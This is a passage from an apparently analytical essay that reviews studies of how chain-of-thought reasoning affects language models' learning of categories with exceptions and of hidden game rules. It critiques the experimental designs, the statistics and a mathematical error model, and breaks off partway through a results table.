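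Persistent errors may not be on the exceptions. A model might misclassify the same two ordinary vehicles on every pass because it has adopted another mistaken rule, such as one about the number of doors. Its errors might also be concentrated in certain lists. Suppose again that GPT-4o learned a fifth of the lists almost at once and never learned the rest. If the learning curve counts completed lists as ten out of ten on all later passes, 80% overall accuracy means the model scored only 75% on the lists it never learned, which is worse than the surface rule would score. If the curve leaves out completed lists, the 80% applies only to the unfinished ones. Liu and colleagues don't say which method they used.

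A count of errors by vehicle would settle the question. A model that strictly follows the climate rule will make all of its errors on the exceptions, while one that errs at random will make only about 20% of its errors there, because two in ten vehicles are exceptions. Williams and colleagues counted errors on the exceptions separately in their charity experiment, but Liu and colleagues report only how many vehicles GPT-4o got right on each pass, not which ones.

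The count would not require a large new study. With CoT, GPT-4o averaged 12.5 passes over each of its 240 lists, or about 3,000 passes in total. At least 2,000 of those came after the fourth pass, during the plateau of about two errors per pass, which gives about 4,000 errors. Liu and colleagues released the datasets for their tasks, so other researchers can repeat the experiment and record which vehicles a model gets wrong.

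### One wrong answer, read closely

The text GPT-4o wrote is the other evidence of what it was doing. Liu and colleagues print one example of a failure, the jungle vehicle described earlier, with license plate G51XVQ. The only vehicle before it drove on glaciers and was in Class A.

GPT-4o first wrote that driving in jungles suggested off-road use, automatic transmissions were common in all sorts of vehicles, cloth seats were more common in personal ones, and two doors might mean a small vehicle. It then wrote that nothing indicated "heavy commercial use, which would typically be associated with Class A vehicles." Liu and colleagues had not given it this association. It probably comes from American commercial driving licences, where Class A covers heavy combinations such as a tractor with a large trailer.

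On this basis, the model's reasoning leaned towards Class B, the correct answer. It then cited the glacier vehicle, which had been in Class A "despite the expectations", as a reason that the usual vehicle classes might not apply here and that another vehicle with a "similar non-commercial descriptor" might also be in Class A. The model's final guess was A, which was wrong.

The climate rule gives the right answer here. If a vehicle that drives on glaciers is Class A, the rule predicts Class B for one that drives in jungles. The model therefore did not err by applying the surface rule to an exception. It missed the rule and grouped the two vehicles together because neither was commercial, although the relevant feature was their difference in climate. Its reply does not contain the words "cold", "warm" or "climate".

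An answer from the first pass, when every plate is new, also can't show how CoT interferes with lookup. An exception on, say, the tenth pass would be more useful, because the context would already contain nine verdicts on the same vehicle. We could then see whether the model notices the repeated plate, mentions it but overrules it, or considers only the descriptor. Liu and colleagues don't print such an example.

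The transcript suggests why GPT-4o took so long to reach 80%. Besides climate, the model had several other ideas, such as commercial use, size and manoeuvrability, and it found something to say about every feature. It may have needed a few passes of corrections to drop the ideas that didn't work. The question may have encouraged this kind of thinking by asking which class the vehicle was "more likely" to be in, which is an odd way to ask about a vehicle whose class is already on record, though natural for a new one.

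### How the task differs from the one given to people

Liu and colleagues describe their experiment as a replication of the one by Williams and colleagues, but they changed it in several ways:

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the reasoning | After seeing the correct category | Before answering |
| Comparison condition | Thinking aloud for the same length of time | A single letter, with no reasoning |
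| Identifying feature | Colour | License plate |
| Category names | Dax and Kez | Class A and Class B |
| Exceptions | A new pair in each pass | Apparently the same in every pass |
| Earlier answers | Only in memory | All in the context |
| Version without exceptions | Half of the participants | None |

Liu and colleagues say they could have asked the models to explain each verdict, as the people did, but changed the timing because they wanted to learn about CoT, which normally comes before an answer. They also consider the two arrangements roughly equivalent, because a model that reasons about the next vehicle will also reason about earlier verdicts. The transcript partly supports this, since GPT-4o discussed the glacier vehicle.

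Still, the timing of an explanation affects how it can do harm. People explained why a vehicle was a Dax after they had answered, so the explanation could only influence later answers, through what they learned or remembered. The model's rationale comes just before its answer and can influence that answer, even if the model could have given the correct label without it. The human experiment therefore shows an effect on learning, while the model experiment may partly show an effect on answering. Having a model explain each verdict and then answer the next question directly could separate the two effects.

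The comparison condition is a bigger problem. Both groups of people talked, but the directly answering models wrote only a letter, so they differed from the CoT models both in whether they reasoned and in how much they wrote. GPT-4o's reply about the jungle vehicle runs to roughly 250 words. At that rate, fifteen passes would fill the context with more than 35,000 words of the model's own reasoning, some of it supporting wrong answers, and this alone might slow learning. Having the model copy out the five features before it answers would be closer to thinking aloud, because it would add text without asking for an explanation.

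License plates replaced colours to make the task more realistic. The change may also have made a rationale less likely to mention the identifying feature, since there is less to say about a plate such as G51XVQ than about a colour. GPT-4o's printed reply omits the plate, even though it comes first in the description. An unusual string of characters should also be easy for a model to match exactly, which would favour direct answering. The substitution could therefore have widened the gap between the two prompts by making chain-of-thought answers less accurate and direct answers more accurate. The category names may have widened it further, because "Dax" and "Kez" have no obvious connection to driving licences.

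The models had the easier task in two respects. They had every verdict in the context, while people had only a few seconds to study each vehicle, so any time people spent on the climate left less for memorising a colour. This trade-off could explain much of the human result, but it does not apply to a model in the same way. On their conference poster, Liu and colleagues explain only the human failure, saying that verbal explanations bias people towards more general rules.

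Liu and colleagues describe making each list once and then taking the model through the same ten vehicles in a new order, and they do not mention new exceptions. If the exceptions kept their labels, unlike those in the human experiment, they were also easier to learn.

In the sample list, all ten descriptors are different, so the descriptor identifies each vehicle just as well as the plate does. A model could score 100% without using the plates, by matching "drives in jungles" to the Class A label it had appeared with earlier, and so on for the other vehicles. If the other lists were similar, using the wrong feature can't by itself explain GPT-4o's plateau. The model would also have had to treat "drives in jungles" as a sign of a warm climate rather than as a phrase it had already seen with a label.

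The most serious omission may be that Liu and colleagues gave the models only lists with a misleading pattern, and never a version without exceptions. In the human study, the comparison with that version was the main evidence that the exceptions caused the harm. We therefore don't know how many passes GPT-4o would have needed with CoT if the climate had always given the right class. If it had needed only two or three, the exceptions would be the likely cause of the delay. If it had still needed six or seven, a good part of the delay would have to come from something else, such as the length of the context or the model's existing associations with commercial vehicles.

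## What happened when the vehicle task and its instructions were changed

Liu and colleagues followed up the vehicle experiment with four smaller tests on GPT-4o. In one they changed the identifying feature, and in the other three they kept the vehicles the same and added a steering prompt to each question. Each change should matter under some explanations of the plateau at 80% and not under others, so the tests give some evidence about its cause.

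### A plate that gives the answer away

For the first test, Liu and colleagues replaced the unique plate with a "license plate type", which was 0 for every Class A vehicle and 1 for every Class B vehicle. The climate descriptors were still misleading for some vehicles. One labelled vehicle was now enough to learn which number went with which class, so there were no individual plates to memorise.

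An ideal learner would have to guess the first vehicle but would then get the other nine right. The guess would be correct half the time, making the first pass perfect. Otherwise the second pass would be perfect, so the learner would need 1.5 passes on average. Direct answering came close, with a mean of 1.84. In several trials GPT-4o guessed the first vehicle correctly and made no errors.

With CoT, GPT-4o failed in 29 of 30 trials. Liu and colleagues stopped these trials after seven passes instead of fifteen, but seven is still far more than the task requires. In the one successful trial, the model made no errors on its second pass.

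Switching to the 0/1 feature may not have helped CoT at all. In the original task, GPT-4o averaged 12.5 passes, so it finished at most (15 − 12.5) / (15 − 7), or 31%, of the lists within seven passes. With the 0/1 feature it finished 3% (95% confidence interval up to about 17%). The plateau therefore can't be due only to plates being hard to remember or match.

With ordinary plates, a learner had to remember individual vehicles to get a perfect score. The 0/1 feature made a general rule possible, "0 means A, 1 means B," which is simpler than the climate rule and right for all ten vehicles. A learner that followed the RULEX model would find this rule in the first stage of its search. When GPT-4o answered directly, it may have used the rule, or it may have copied the label of an earlier vehicle with the same number. Both methods give the same answers, so the result doesn't show that direct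 answering relies on lookup. It does show that CoT can keep a model from using a reliable feature even when that feature supports a simple rule.

### Three added instructions

For the other tests, Liu and colleagues restored the original plates and added an instruction to both the direct and the CoT prompts. In the first of these tests, they told GPT-4o to "focus on the license plate" and "not the other features". In the second, they told it to "first carefully check if any previously seen vehicles match" the plate, and to keep track as it went. In the third, they combined the two instructions. The limit was again fifteen passes.

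| Added instruction | Trials per prompt | Mean passes, direct | Perfect pass reached, CoT | Mean passes, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original experiment) | 240 | 2.9 | Not reported | 12.5 |
| Focus on the plate | 30 | 4.17 | 11 of 30 | 10.47 |
| Check for a matching plate | 15 | 2.2 | 14 of 15 | 3.6 |
| Both | 15 | 2 | 15 of 15 | 2 |

When given both instructions, GPT-4o labeled everything correctly on its second pass in every trial, whether or not it reasoned first. So the model could reason in writing and still find the right label, but it usually didn't without the instructions.

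The instruction to focus on the plate helped much less. Liu and colleagues report that it significantly reduced the number of passes with CoT (p < 0.05), but their interval for the new mean, 8.19 to 12.74, includes the old mean of 12.5. If we treat 12.5 as exact, the p-value is about 0.04 in a one-sided test and about 0.08 in a two-sided test. We also don't know how many of the original 240 lists GPT-4o learned with CoT, so learning 11 of 30 might not be an improvement.

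This instruction also seems to have slowed direct answering, from a mean of 2.9 passes to 4.17. Without it, GPT-4o consistently finished by the third pass, but with it, some trials must have taken five or more. The model may have slowed because it was now supposed to ignore the descriptors, which can identify vehicles just as well as the plates do, or because it began to look for a pattern in the plates' letters and digits. Liu and colleagues did not investigate the slowdown, and with 30 trials some of it could be chance.

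The instruction to check for a match was more effective, probably because it gave the model a method. A model told only which feature matters can still look for a general rule about plates, which doesn't exist. The samples are small, but they support a difference between the two instructions, since the 95% interval is about 20% to 56% for 11 of 30 and starts at 68% for 14 of 15. They don't establish that the combination is better than checking for a match alone. Liu and colleagues also didn't test the method without naming the feature, for example by asking GPT-4o to check whether it had seen the same vehicle before.

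### Quick success or none

If the 19 failures are counted as fifteen passes each, the overall mean of 10.47 passes implies that the 11 successful trials took 2.6 passes on average. The published interval is almost exactly what this split would produce.

So when CoT worked, it worked almost immediately. If GPT-4o had instead had the same chance of a perfect pass each time, starting with the second, it would have needed a chance of about 3% per pass to succeed in about 11 of 30 trials. Its successes would then have come on the eighth pass on average. Successes came early in the other tests too. By the same calculation, the 14 successes with the matching instruction took an average of 2.8 passes, and the only success with the 0/1 feature came on the second pass.

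A model that has not learned the list by the third or fourth pass therefore seems unlikely to learn it later, even though the correct answers keep accumulating. Either something in the conversation makes an early failure permanent, or some lists are much harder. Liu and colleagues could test which by running each list several times with the vehicles in different orders. If the same lists failed every time, the cause would be in the lists, but if a list failed in only some runs, the cause would more likely be what the model wrote early on.

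### Four explanations for the plateau

Liu and colleagues' preferred explanation is a bias towards general rules. This fits both the better first pass with CoT and the plateau at exactly the share of vehicles that obey the climate rule. It could also explain why the instruction to check for a match worked so well, since that instruction calls for comparing individual cases instead of searching for a rule.

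The 0/1 test results don't fit this explanation well. A model that prefers the broadest rule should have switched from climate, which covers eight vehicles, to plate type, which covers ten, but GPT-4o with CoT almost never did. In the 2010 robot experiments, people who explained were more likely than others to make the corresponding switch, from body shape to feet. If the model does prefer general rules, it must prefer some kinds of rule for a reason other than how many cases they cover.

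That reason could be prior knowledge. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about glaciers, jungles and the vehicles that suit them, and it evidently associates "Class A" with heavy commercial vehicles. That knowledge doesn't connect a 0 with Class A. If anything, it makes the plate type seem irrelevant, since authorities don't normally assign number plates according to the climate a car is built for. A rationale is made up of statements that sound like reasons, and "it drives on glaciers" sounds more like a reason than "its plate type is 0".

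There is evidence of a similar effect in people. Williams and Lombrozo (2013), in *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, taught participants two categories of robot that differed in foot shape and other features. Some participants learned nonsense names for the categories, while others learned meaningful names, such as "indoor robots" and "outdoor robots", which suggest that flat or pointy feet might suit different surfaces. Participants who both explained and saw meaningful names were the most likely to discover the pattern that fitted their prior knowledge, and the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. Explaining did not help people find more patterns overall. Participants who explained also relied less on prior knowledge when they believed it was irrelevant to the categories.

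The small transformers that Chan and colleagues trained compared new items with examples given in the context, but generalised by rule from information stored in their weights. GPT-4o's weights store the meaning of "glacier", while the class of D56KLM appears only in the context. A rationale might therefore favour the climate rule by bringing in knowledge from the weights, but nobody has tested this on the vehicles.

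However, prior knowledge can't make the failure inevitable. GPT-4o learned every list when it received both instructions, even though the steering prompts left every descriptor and class name unchanged. Direct answering also worked with the same words. At most, the wording determines a rationale's topic when the prompt doesn't specify one.

A third explanation is that the model sticks to a mistaken rule because its earlier rationales remain in the conversation. By the second pass, the conversation contains ten explanations that the model wrote, many of them about climate or commercial use, and a model trained to continue text may continue in the same way. This would explain why the model succeeds either quickly or not at all, since mentioning the plates early on would give it good examples to follow, while starting with climate would give it more and more bad ones.

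Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found this kind of persistence in a simpler task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each word a number, then one word per turn, and asked them to keep a running total. They also rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, number a series of records, and made one of its counts ten too high. The model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When Serval put the correct count in front of every later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. A steering prompt repeated with every vehicle may work in a similar way.

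In both of these experiments, the model was never told that its earlier answer was wrong, whereas GPT-4o was corrected after every error, so its mistakes should have been easier to abandon. Earlier rationales also can't explain where the mistaken rule came from, since the first few vehicles have hardly any rationales before them. They more plausibly explain why the rule lasted.

The fourth explanation, that rationales simply make the context too long, has the least support. With the 0/1 feature, GPT-4o could work out the next answer from the previous vehicle and its verdict, without searching a long conversation, but CoT still failed. With both instructions, the model's second pass was perfect even though the context already held ten or more of its rationales. Those rationales may have been shorter than usual, and Liu and colleagues don't report their length, but context length can hardly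 be what stops most models from using a feature in the current question.

Sinha and colleagues likewise found that length alone did little to reduce the accuracy of the largest models they tested. These models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was correct, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

The most likely account combines the second and third explanations. The wording suggests an idea about climate or commercial vehicles, the model writes it down, and later rationales repeat it. This is a conjecture, because Liu and colleagues don't print any rationales from the follow-up tests.

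### How to separate the explanations

The most informative test would be to delete the old rationales but keep each vehicle's description, the model's letter and the verdict. GPT-4o would still reason about the current vehicle, but without access to its earlier reasoning. If it learned the lists quickly, the harm must have come from the accumulated text. If it stayed at 80%, the new rationale alone would be enough to cause the plateau.

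Deleting old rationales removes their content and also shortens the conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, separated these effects in conversations where a user reveals a task bit by bit. They replaced a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either written once or repeated to match the length of the original reply. In 264 conversations with five models, including GPT-4o, the score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and by 0.068 with the long one. The benefit therefore came from removing what the models had written rather than from shortening the conversation.

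Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, made a similar replacement with GPT-5.2. They took 96 replies in which the model had carried over a mistake or a mistaken assumption from an earlier reply, and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 problems disappeared, which is not very surprising, since a model can't carry over a mistake from a reply that is no longer there. A more informative result is that removing earlier replies also restored some of the accuracy that models lose when they receive a maths problem in pieces.

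The same replacements would work on the vehicle task. To test the influence of wording, we could also replace the climate descriptors with two made-up words, one for each climate, and give the classes made-up names. The climate rule would still be right for eight vehicles in ten, but the model would have no prior knowledge about it. If each explanation were the only cause, the results would be:

| Cause of the plateau | Made-up words | Old rationales deleted | Old rationales replaced by filler of equal length |
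|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for broad patterns | Plateau remains | Plateau remains | Plateau remains |
| Prior knowledge from the wording | Plateau disappears | Plateau remains | Plateau remains |
| Old rationales repeat the wrong rule | Plateau remains | Plateau disappears | Plateau disappears |
| Longer context | Plateau remains | Plateau disappears | Plateau remains |

Each row is different, so the three tests together could identify a single cause. If several causes contribute, each change might raise accuracy only partly. Every version would also need a direct-answering run, because the made-up words would no longer identify individual vehicles as the original descriptors did.

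When Sinha and colleagues removed earlier reasoning from the history, the Gemma 3 models stopped reasoning, even though the prompt told them to think step by step. They were apparently imitating the short answers that remained. Deleting GPT-4o's rationales might therefore turn CoT into direct answering, and an experimenter could mistake the improvement for an effect of removing the old rationales. One remedy is to list the earlier vehicles, guesses and verdicts inside the current question, so that there are no short replies to imitate. The experimenter should then check that the model writes a rationale each time.

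Deletion is not a safe general remedy either. Across all 2,973 conversations that Li and colleagues studied, replacing earlier replies raised the average score by only 0.027. It lowered scores on coding tasks by 0.133, presumably because the models needed the code they had already written.

### How to detect a plateau when the right feature is unknown

The steering prompts worked because Liu and colleagues had built the lists and knew that the plate was the decisive feature. Someone who believed in the climate rule could have told GPT-4o to focus on the descriptor instead, which would probably have made its performance worse. A user with real data often doesn't know which feature to trust, but can still check whether a model is using an imperfect rule.

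The user needs a set of items with known labels. The model labels the whole set several times, in a new order each time, and the user gives it the correct label after each answer. It is best to do this once with direct answering and once with CoT. If accuracy levels off below 100%, the model is failing to use information it already has.

About eight passes should be enough to show both the rise in accuracy and the plateau, since GPT-4o with CoT took four or five passes to reach its plateau. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question, with detailed feedback after every wrong answer from a second model that had the solution. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then slowed below the level that the feedback should have made possible. This happened even to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, in which the model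 reasons at length before it answers.

The next step is to record which items the model gets wrong. A user who doesn't know the rule can't mark the exceptions in advance, but can find them by looking for repeated errors. If a model made random errors on 20% of items, the chance of it getting a particular item wrong five times in a row would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, and the chance of this happening to any of ten items would be about 0.3%. An item that the model misses on five consecutive passes is therefore almost certainly an exception to some rule it is following. The rule may appear in the model's rationales for that item, and the user can check it against the other items.

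It helps to score each exception separately, because even an average over the exceptions can mislead. Heffernan and colleagues had people learn which flowers preferred sun and which preferred shade, with one exception in each category. Among people who saw the exceptions from the start, accuracy on the two exceptions together was close to chance in the final test, but they got one right about 76% of the time and the other only about 31% of the time. Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so a score well below 50% is a sign that a rule is producing the wrong answer.

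Once the user has found a plateau, the simplest thing to try is direct answering. The user could also tell the model to check whether the same item has appeared before. This doesn't require the user to know the identifying feature, but Liu and colleagues did not test the instruction in that form. Either way, the user should score all the items again, not just the exceptions, because an aid can help with one part of a task and harm another. When Serval listed the codes that Qwen3-8B had already seen, the model's chance of a first recognition error at each step fell from 0.39% to 0.19%, but the model lost count of the records in all 20 runs, which never happened without the list.

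The user should also hold back some labelled items for testing, because a model that relies on lookup can score 100% on repeated items and still have to guess at new ones.

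## Hidden special rules in games, and models trained to reason

GPT-4o reasoned about the vehicles only because the prompt told it to. Developers have since trained many models to reason at length before every answer, which could weaken or strengthen the habit of settling for an imperfect rule. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on games with hidden rules, and found the reasoning models worse at working out the unusual rules. The same team published a fuller version at the NeurIPS conference later that year, as *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues).

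### Working out the rules from a transcript

Jin and colleagues gave models transcripts of chess, Texas Hold'em poker, a dice game and blackjack. They didn't describe the rules, and asked the models to state the rules that the play had followed. Some rules were ordinary, while others were special rules that the researchers had made up:

| Game | An ordinary rule | A special rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Move any number of squares diagonally | Move any number of squares in a straight line, then exactly two squares vertically |
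| Texas Hold'em | Three of a kind beats two pairs | Five consecutive primes, such as 2-3-5-7-jack, beat three of a kind |
| Dice | A roll with a pair beats a roll judged by its total | A roll with a prime total beats everything, even three identical dice |
| Blackjack | A hand above 21 is bust | A hand with a prime total wins, even above 21 |

Each chess transcript had eight types of piece, four with ordinary rules and four with special ones. The researchers had six rules of each kind, so there were 15 ways to choose four, and they used all 15 × 15 = 225 combinations. Each rule therefore applied in two thirds of the transcripts, or 150. Every piece moved at least three times, on a board 8 to 15 squares wide. The other games had fewer transcripts, with 100 for poker and 36 each for dice and blackjack. Each dice or blackjack rule appeared in only 18 transcripts, so one transcript changes a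 model's score on a rule by almost six percentage points.

Four of the eight models were reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ and xAI's Grok-3-Mini. The other four, from the same developers, were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2. GPT-4o also judged whether each model's version of a rule meant the same as the true rule, by majority over three attempts. The majority view of three human annotators matched its verdict in all 100 cases they checked. However, o3 had written all 100 of those rules, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-4o was more lenient towards rules it had written itself.

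Most models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right. In chess, they couldn't do this just by remembering how pieces normally move, because the researchers shuffled the rules but kept the pieces' familiar names. In one sample entry, a king makes a knight's move. The reasoning models handled such conflicts well, so prior knowledge of chess can't have misled them much.

The special rules were harder for every model, and hardest for the reasoning models. In their summary, Jin and colleagues say that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65% on the special chess rule shown above, and that their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. Their own detailed results agree for GPT-4o and o3 but not for DeepSeek, where V3 scored 48% and two releases of R1 scored 34% and 38%. The full set of special chess rules gives a better picture:

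| Special chess rule | GPT-4o | o3 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, then two squares vertically | 57% | 21% | 48% | 38% |
| Diagonal line, then two squares along the other diagonal | 35% | 18% | 48% | 17% |
| Three squares in one direction, then one down | 28% | 5% | 14% | 8% |
| Jump to the mirror position across the nearest blocking piece | 68% | 35% | 46% | 18% |
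| Swap places with a piece up to three squares away | 18% | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| Straight line, then one square diagonally | 42% | 11% | 19% | 11% |
| Average | 41% | 17% | 31% | 17% |

With 150 transcripts per rule, the ten-point gap between V3 and R1 on the first rule could be chance, but the gaps of about thirty points on the second and fourth rules are too large to be. On average, R1 found about half as many special rules as V3, and OpenAI's reasoning model found fewer than half as many as GPT-4o.

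### Whether the reasoning caused the gap

The paired models differ in size as well as reasoning. In the main experiment, Jin and colleagues ran a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. QwQ also has 32 billion, and Grok-3-Mini is small, as its name suggests. The reasoning models might have done worse simply because most of them were smaller.

The conference version tries to address this by comparing models released closer together. It pairs V3 with the May 2025 release of R1, and GPT-4o with o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model that averaged 17% on the special chess rules, as o3 did. The gap remained, so model size is a less likely explanation. But training a model to reason can change more than how much it writes before answering, including which hypotheses it favours, how it reads a transcript and how it words a rule. Comparing two differently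 trained models can't separate these changes from the effect of the rationale.

A closer test would ask one model to answer with and without reasoning. Jin and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, which averaged 41.3% on the special chess rules without the extra instruction and 41.6% with it. These similar scores are weak evidence that CoT prompting is harmless here, because the experiment probably didn't test it. The instruction told the model to think step by step, extract the rule first and then explain its reasoning. If GPT-4o followed that order, it stated the rule before writing any explanation, so the explanation could not affect the rule.

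Another problem with the scoring is that different rules can fit the same moves. Jin and colleagues give an example in which a model supposedly reasoned correctly but then stated the wrong rule. The true rule was a straight line followed by one diagonal square, but the model's rule ended with one vertical square instead. The piece moved from c3 to f4. It could have gone two squares across to e3 and then one diagonally, following the true rule, or three squares across to f3 and then one up, following the model's rule. The transcript lists only the starting and final squares, so both rules explain the move.

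A move whose straight part runs up or down the board would normally tell the two rules apart. But if the straight part is equally likely to run sideways, a piece that moves three times has a one in eight chance of never making such a move. The judge would then reject a rule that fits everything the model saw. This affects all models, and there's no evidence that it explains the gap between them. Still, a model that considers many hypotheses may be more likely to settle on an unusual rule that fits the moves but differs from the official one. Checking each rejected rule against the transcript would show how often the judge rejected a rule that fit the moves.

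### Special rules compared with exceptions

Jin and colleagues describe the special rules as "exception-based or hidden", but the special chess rules are not exceptions to the ordinary ones, because the two kinds of rule apply to different pieces. The special chess rules are just more complicated, usually because they combine two movements.

The other three games come closer to rules with exceptions. A blackjack hand of 23 would normally lose, but it wins under the special rule because 23 is prime. But a model that works out the prime rule can apply it to hands it has never seen. These exceptions are predictable, like the newborn creatures that broke the habitat rule in Kon and Lombrozo's experiment, whereas nothing about the jungle vehicle in Class A predicts that it will break the climate rule.

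Lookup would also be useless in these games, because the model has to state a general rule rather than repeat a label. So if direct answering really was better here, it was better at finding patterns, which is what explaining helped people do in the robot experiments. The games may show a weakness in reasoning models, but that weakness isn't simply another form of the vehicle plateau.

### The mathematics of a misdirected step

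Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical model of how reasoning can make an answer worse. They represent the correct answer as a point in space and the model's current belief as another point. The error e is the difference between the two. Each step of reasoning changes the error according to

e_k = (1 − γα)e_(k−1) − γε

Here e_(k−1) is the error before step k, and e_k is the error after it. The number α, between −1 and 1, measures how well the step addresses what is wrong with the model's current belief. It is 1 when the step addresses exactly what is wrong, 0 when the step is irrelevant, and negative when the step points in the wrong direction. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how far the model moves its belief in response. ε is random noise, such as a slip in carrying out the step.

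Suppose that γ is 0.5 and there is no noise. A well-aimed step with α = 1 multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it halves the error. A misdirected step with α = −0.5 multiplies it by 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so it adds a quarter. Starting from an error of 8, four steps of each kind give:

| Steps taken | Well aimed (α = 1) | Irrelevant (α = 0) | Misdirected (α = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
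| 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 19.5 |

Misdirected steps build on one another, so a longer rationale can do more damage than a short one. But with these numbers, one well-aimed step makes up for three misdirected ones, since 8 × 1.25³ × 0.5 is 7.8. Reasoning makes the answer worse overall only if well-aimed steps are rare, or if misdirected steps are much more harmful than in this example. On the vehicle task, a sentence about warm climates would be a well-aimed step for eight vehicles and a misdirected one for the two exceptions.

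Jin and colleagues also claim to prove that reasoning has an ideal length, beyond which the expected error always rises. The claim fails even in the simplest case they consider, where γ and α stay the same at every step. Let ρ stand for 1 − γα, b for the squared error at the start and σ² for the variance of the noise. If α is positive, their formula for the expected squared error after N steps can take the form

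E(N) = L + (b − L)ρ^(2N), where L = γ²σ² / (1 − ρ²)

Since ρ is between 0 and 1, ρ^(2N) shrinks with every step, so the error moves steadily towards L and can't first fall and then rise. It falls at every step if it starts above L and rises at every step if it starts below. For example, with γ = 0.5, α = 1 and σ² = 1, L is one third, and an initial squared error of 16 falls to 4.25, 1.31 and 0.58 over the first three steps.

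The proof wrongly assumes that noise accumulates without limit. A well-aimed step reduces all of the existing error, including the part from earlier noise. An ideal length could still exist if the steps became less well aimed or the model overreacted to them as it went on, but the proof doesn't show that either happens. Jin and colleagues also don't estimate α or γ for any real rationale. The recursion clearly describes how mistakes can build up, but it doesn't predict when a model will make them.

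### Mostly misplaced arithmetic

To see what went wrong in practice, Jin and colleagues classified the errors in the rationales of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok-3-Mini. Two annotators who independently labelled the same 100 outputs agreed on 90 of them. The share of each kind of error varied across the three models and four games:

| Kind of error | What the model did | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
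| Misplaced arithmetic | Applied calculations to something that isn't a matter of numbers | 40–61% |
| Overgeneralisation | Drew a broad rule from a few examples without checking it | 10–29% |
| Invented rule | Proposed a rule with no support in the transcript | 11–26% |
| Poor choice of question | Investigated something irrelevant | 3–14% |
| Poor conclusion | Misstated a rule it had found, or stopped at the wrong time | 1–8% |

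In one example of misplaced arithmetic, a piece moved from b1 to i3, seven squares across and two up. The model calculated the straight-line distance as 7.28 and concluded that the piece could move anywhere within a distance of about 8. The true rule was a straight line followed by two squares vertically, so the two squares up were the important part. In an example of overgeneralisation, the true rule was three squares in one direction and then one down, but the model concluded that the piece could move three or four squares in any direction.

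Of the errors in the games, overgeneralisation is the most like applying the climate rule to every vehicle. Misplaced arithmetic, the most common error, has no obvious counterpart in the vehicle task, because the vehicles have almost no numbers to calculate with. It therefore does little to explain why GPT-4o levelled off on that task.

Jin and colleagues list 1,109 errors for DeepSeek-R1 in chess, but their accuracy figures imply that it got only about 817 rules wrong, so either some wrong answers contribute several errors or the errors come from additional runs. It is also strange to call arithmetic misplaced in a dice game where one special rule depends on whether the total is prime. And if models keep making the same kind of mistake, their errors in one direction behave more like a negative α than like the random noise that the recursion assumes for errors made while carrying out a step.

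### More structure, better rules

Jin and colleagues then tried to improve the reasoning with three kinds of help. The first was a template that told the model to list the pieces or cards, propose rules and check them against the transcript. The second was a sample of reasoning that looked for patterns without calculating anything, and included the remark "There's no need for math here". The third was a limit of 1,000 tokens, with an instruction to stop as soon as the answer was clear. The average scores on the six special chess rules were:

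| Model | No help | Template | Sample without arithmetic | Token limit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 22% | 45% | 30% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 18% | 36% | 17% | 41% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 11% | 14% | 31% | 18% | 30% |
| QwQ | 9% | 10% | 23% | 14% | 22% |

With all three, o3 did better than GPT-4o had without help. Reasoning models could therefore find many of the special rules, just as GPT-4o could classify every vehicle once it had a steering prompt to check for matching plates. In both cases, though, the prompt came from people who already knew what was going wrong. The sample without arithmetic helped by far the most, and it targets the most common error in the researchers' own classification. The detailed chess results don't include GPT-4o with the same help, so we can't tell whether it would have improved as much.

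The token limit is a better test of whether the models reasoned too much, because it gives them no hint about what to look for. It raised o3's average by 13 points but DeepSeek-R1's by only 3. Long reasoning seems to have been part of the problem for some models, but the content of their reasoning mattered more.

Jin and colleagues also tried the combined help on 20 problems from a mathematics competition. o3's score rose from 45% to 65%, a gain of four problems that could easily be due to chance.

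### Switching reasoning on and off

Some recent models can answer with or without a reasoning phase, which users control with a setting. This avoids comparing a large model with a small one. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, used such a setting to test how well models handle individual characters, for example by deciding whether a string is a palindrome. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, gave two small models 6,828 multiple-choice science questions, with or without short notes that could be helpful, irrelevant or wrong. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, used 100 puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, such as whether to walk or drive a rental car back to an agency across the street. The results were:

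| Study | Task | Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larni and colleagues | Palindromes, no examples | Qwen3.6-27B | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| Larni and colleagues | Palindromes, one example | Qwen3.6-27B | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Larni and colleagues | Palindromes, four examples | Qwen3.6-27B | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Science, no notes | Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 96.2% |
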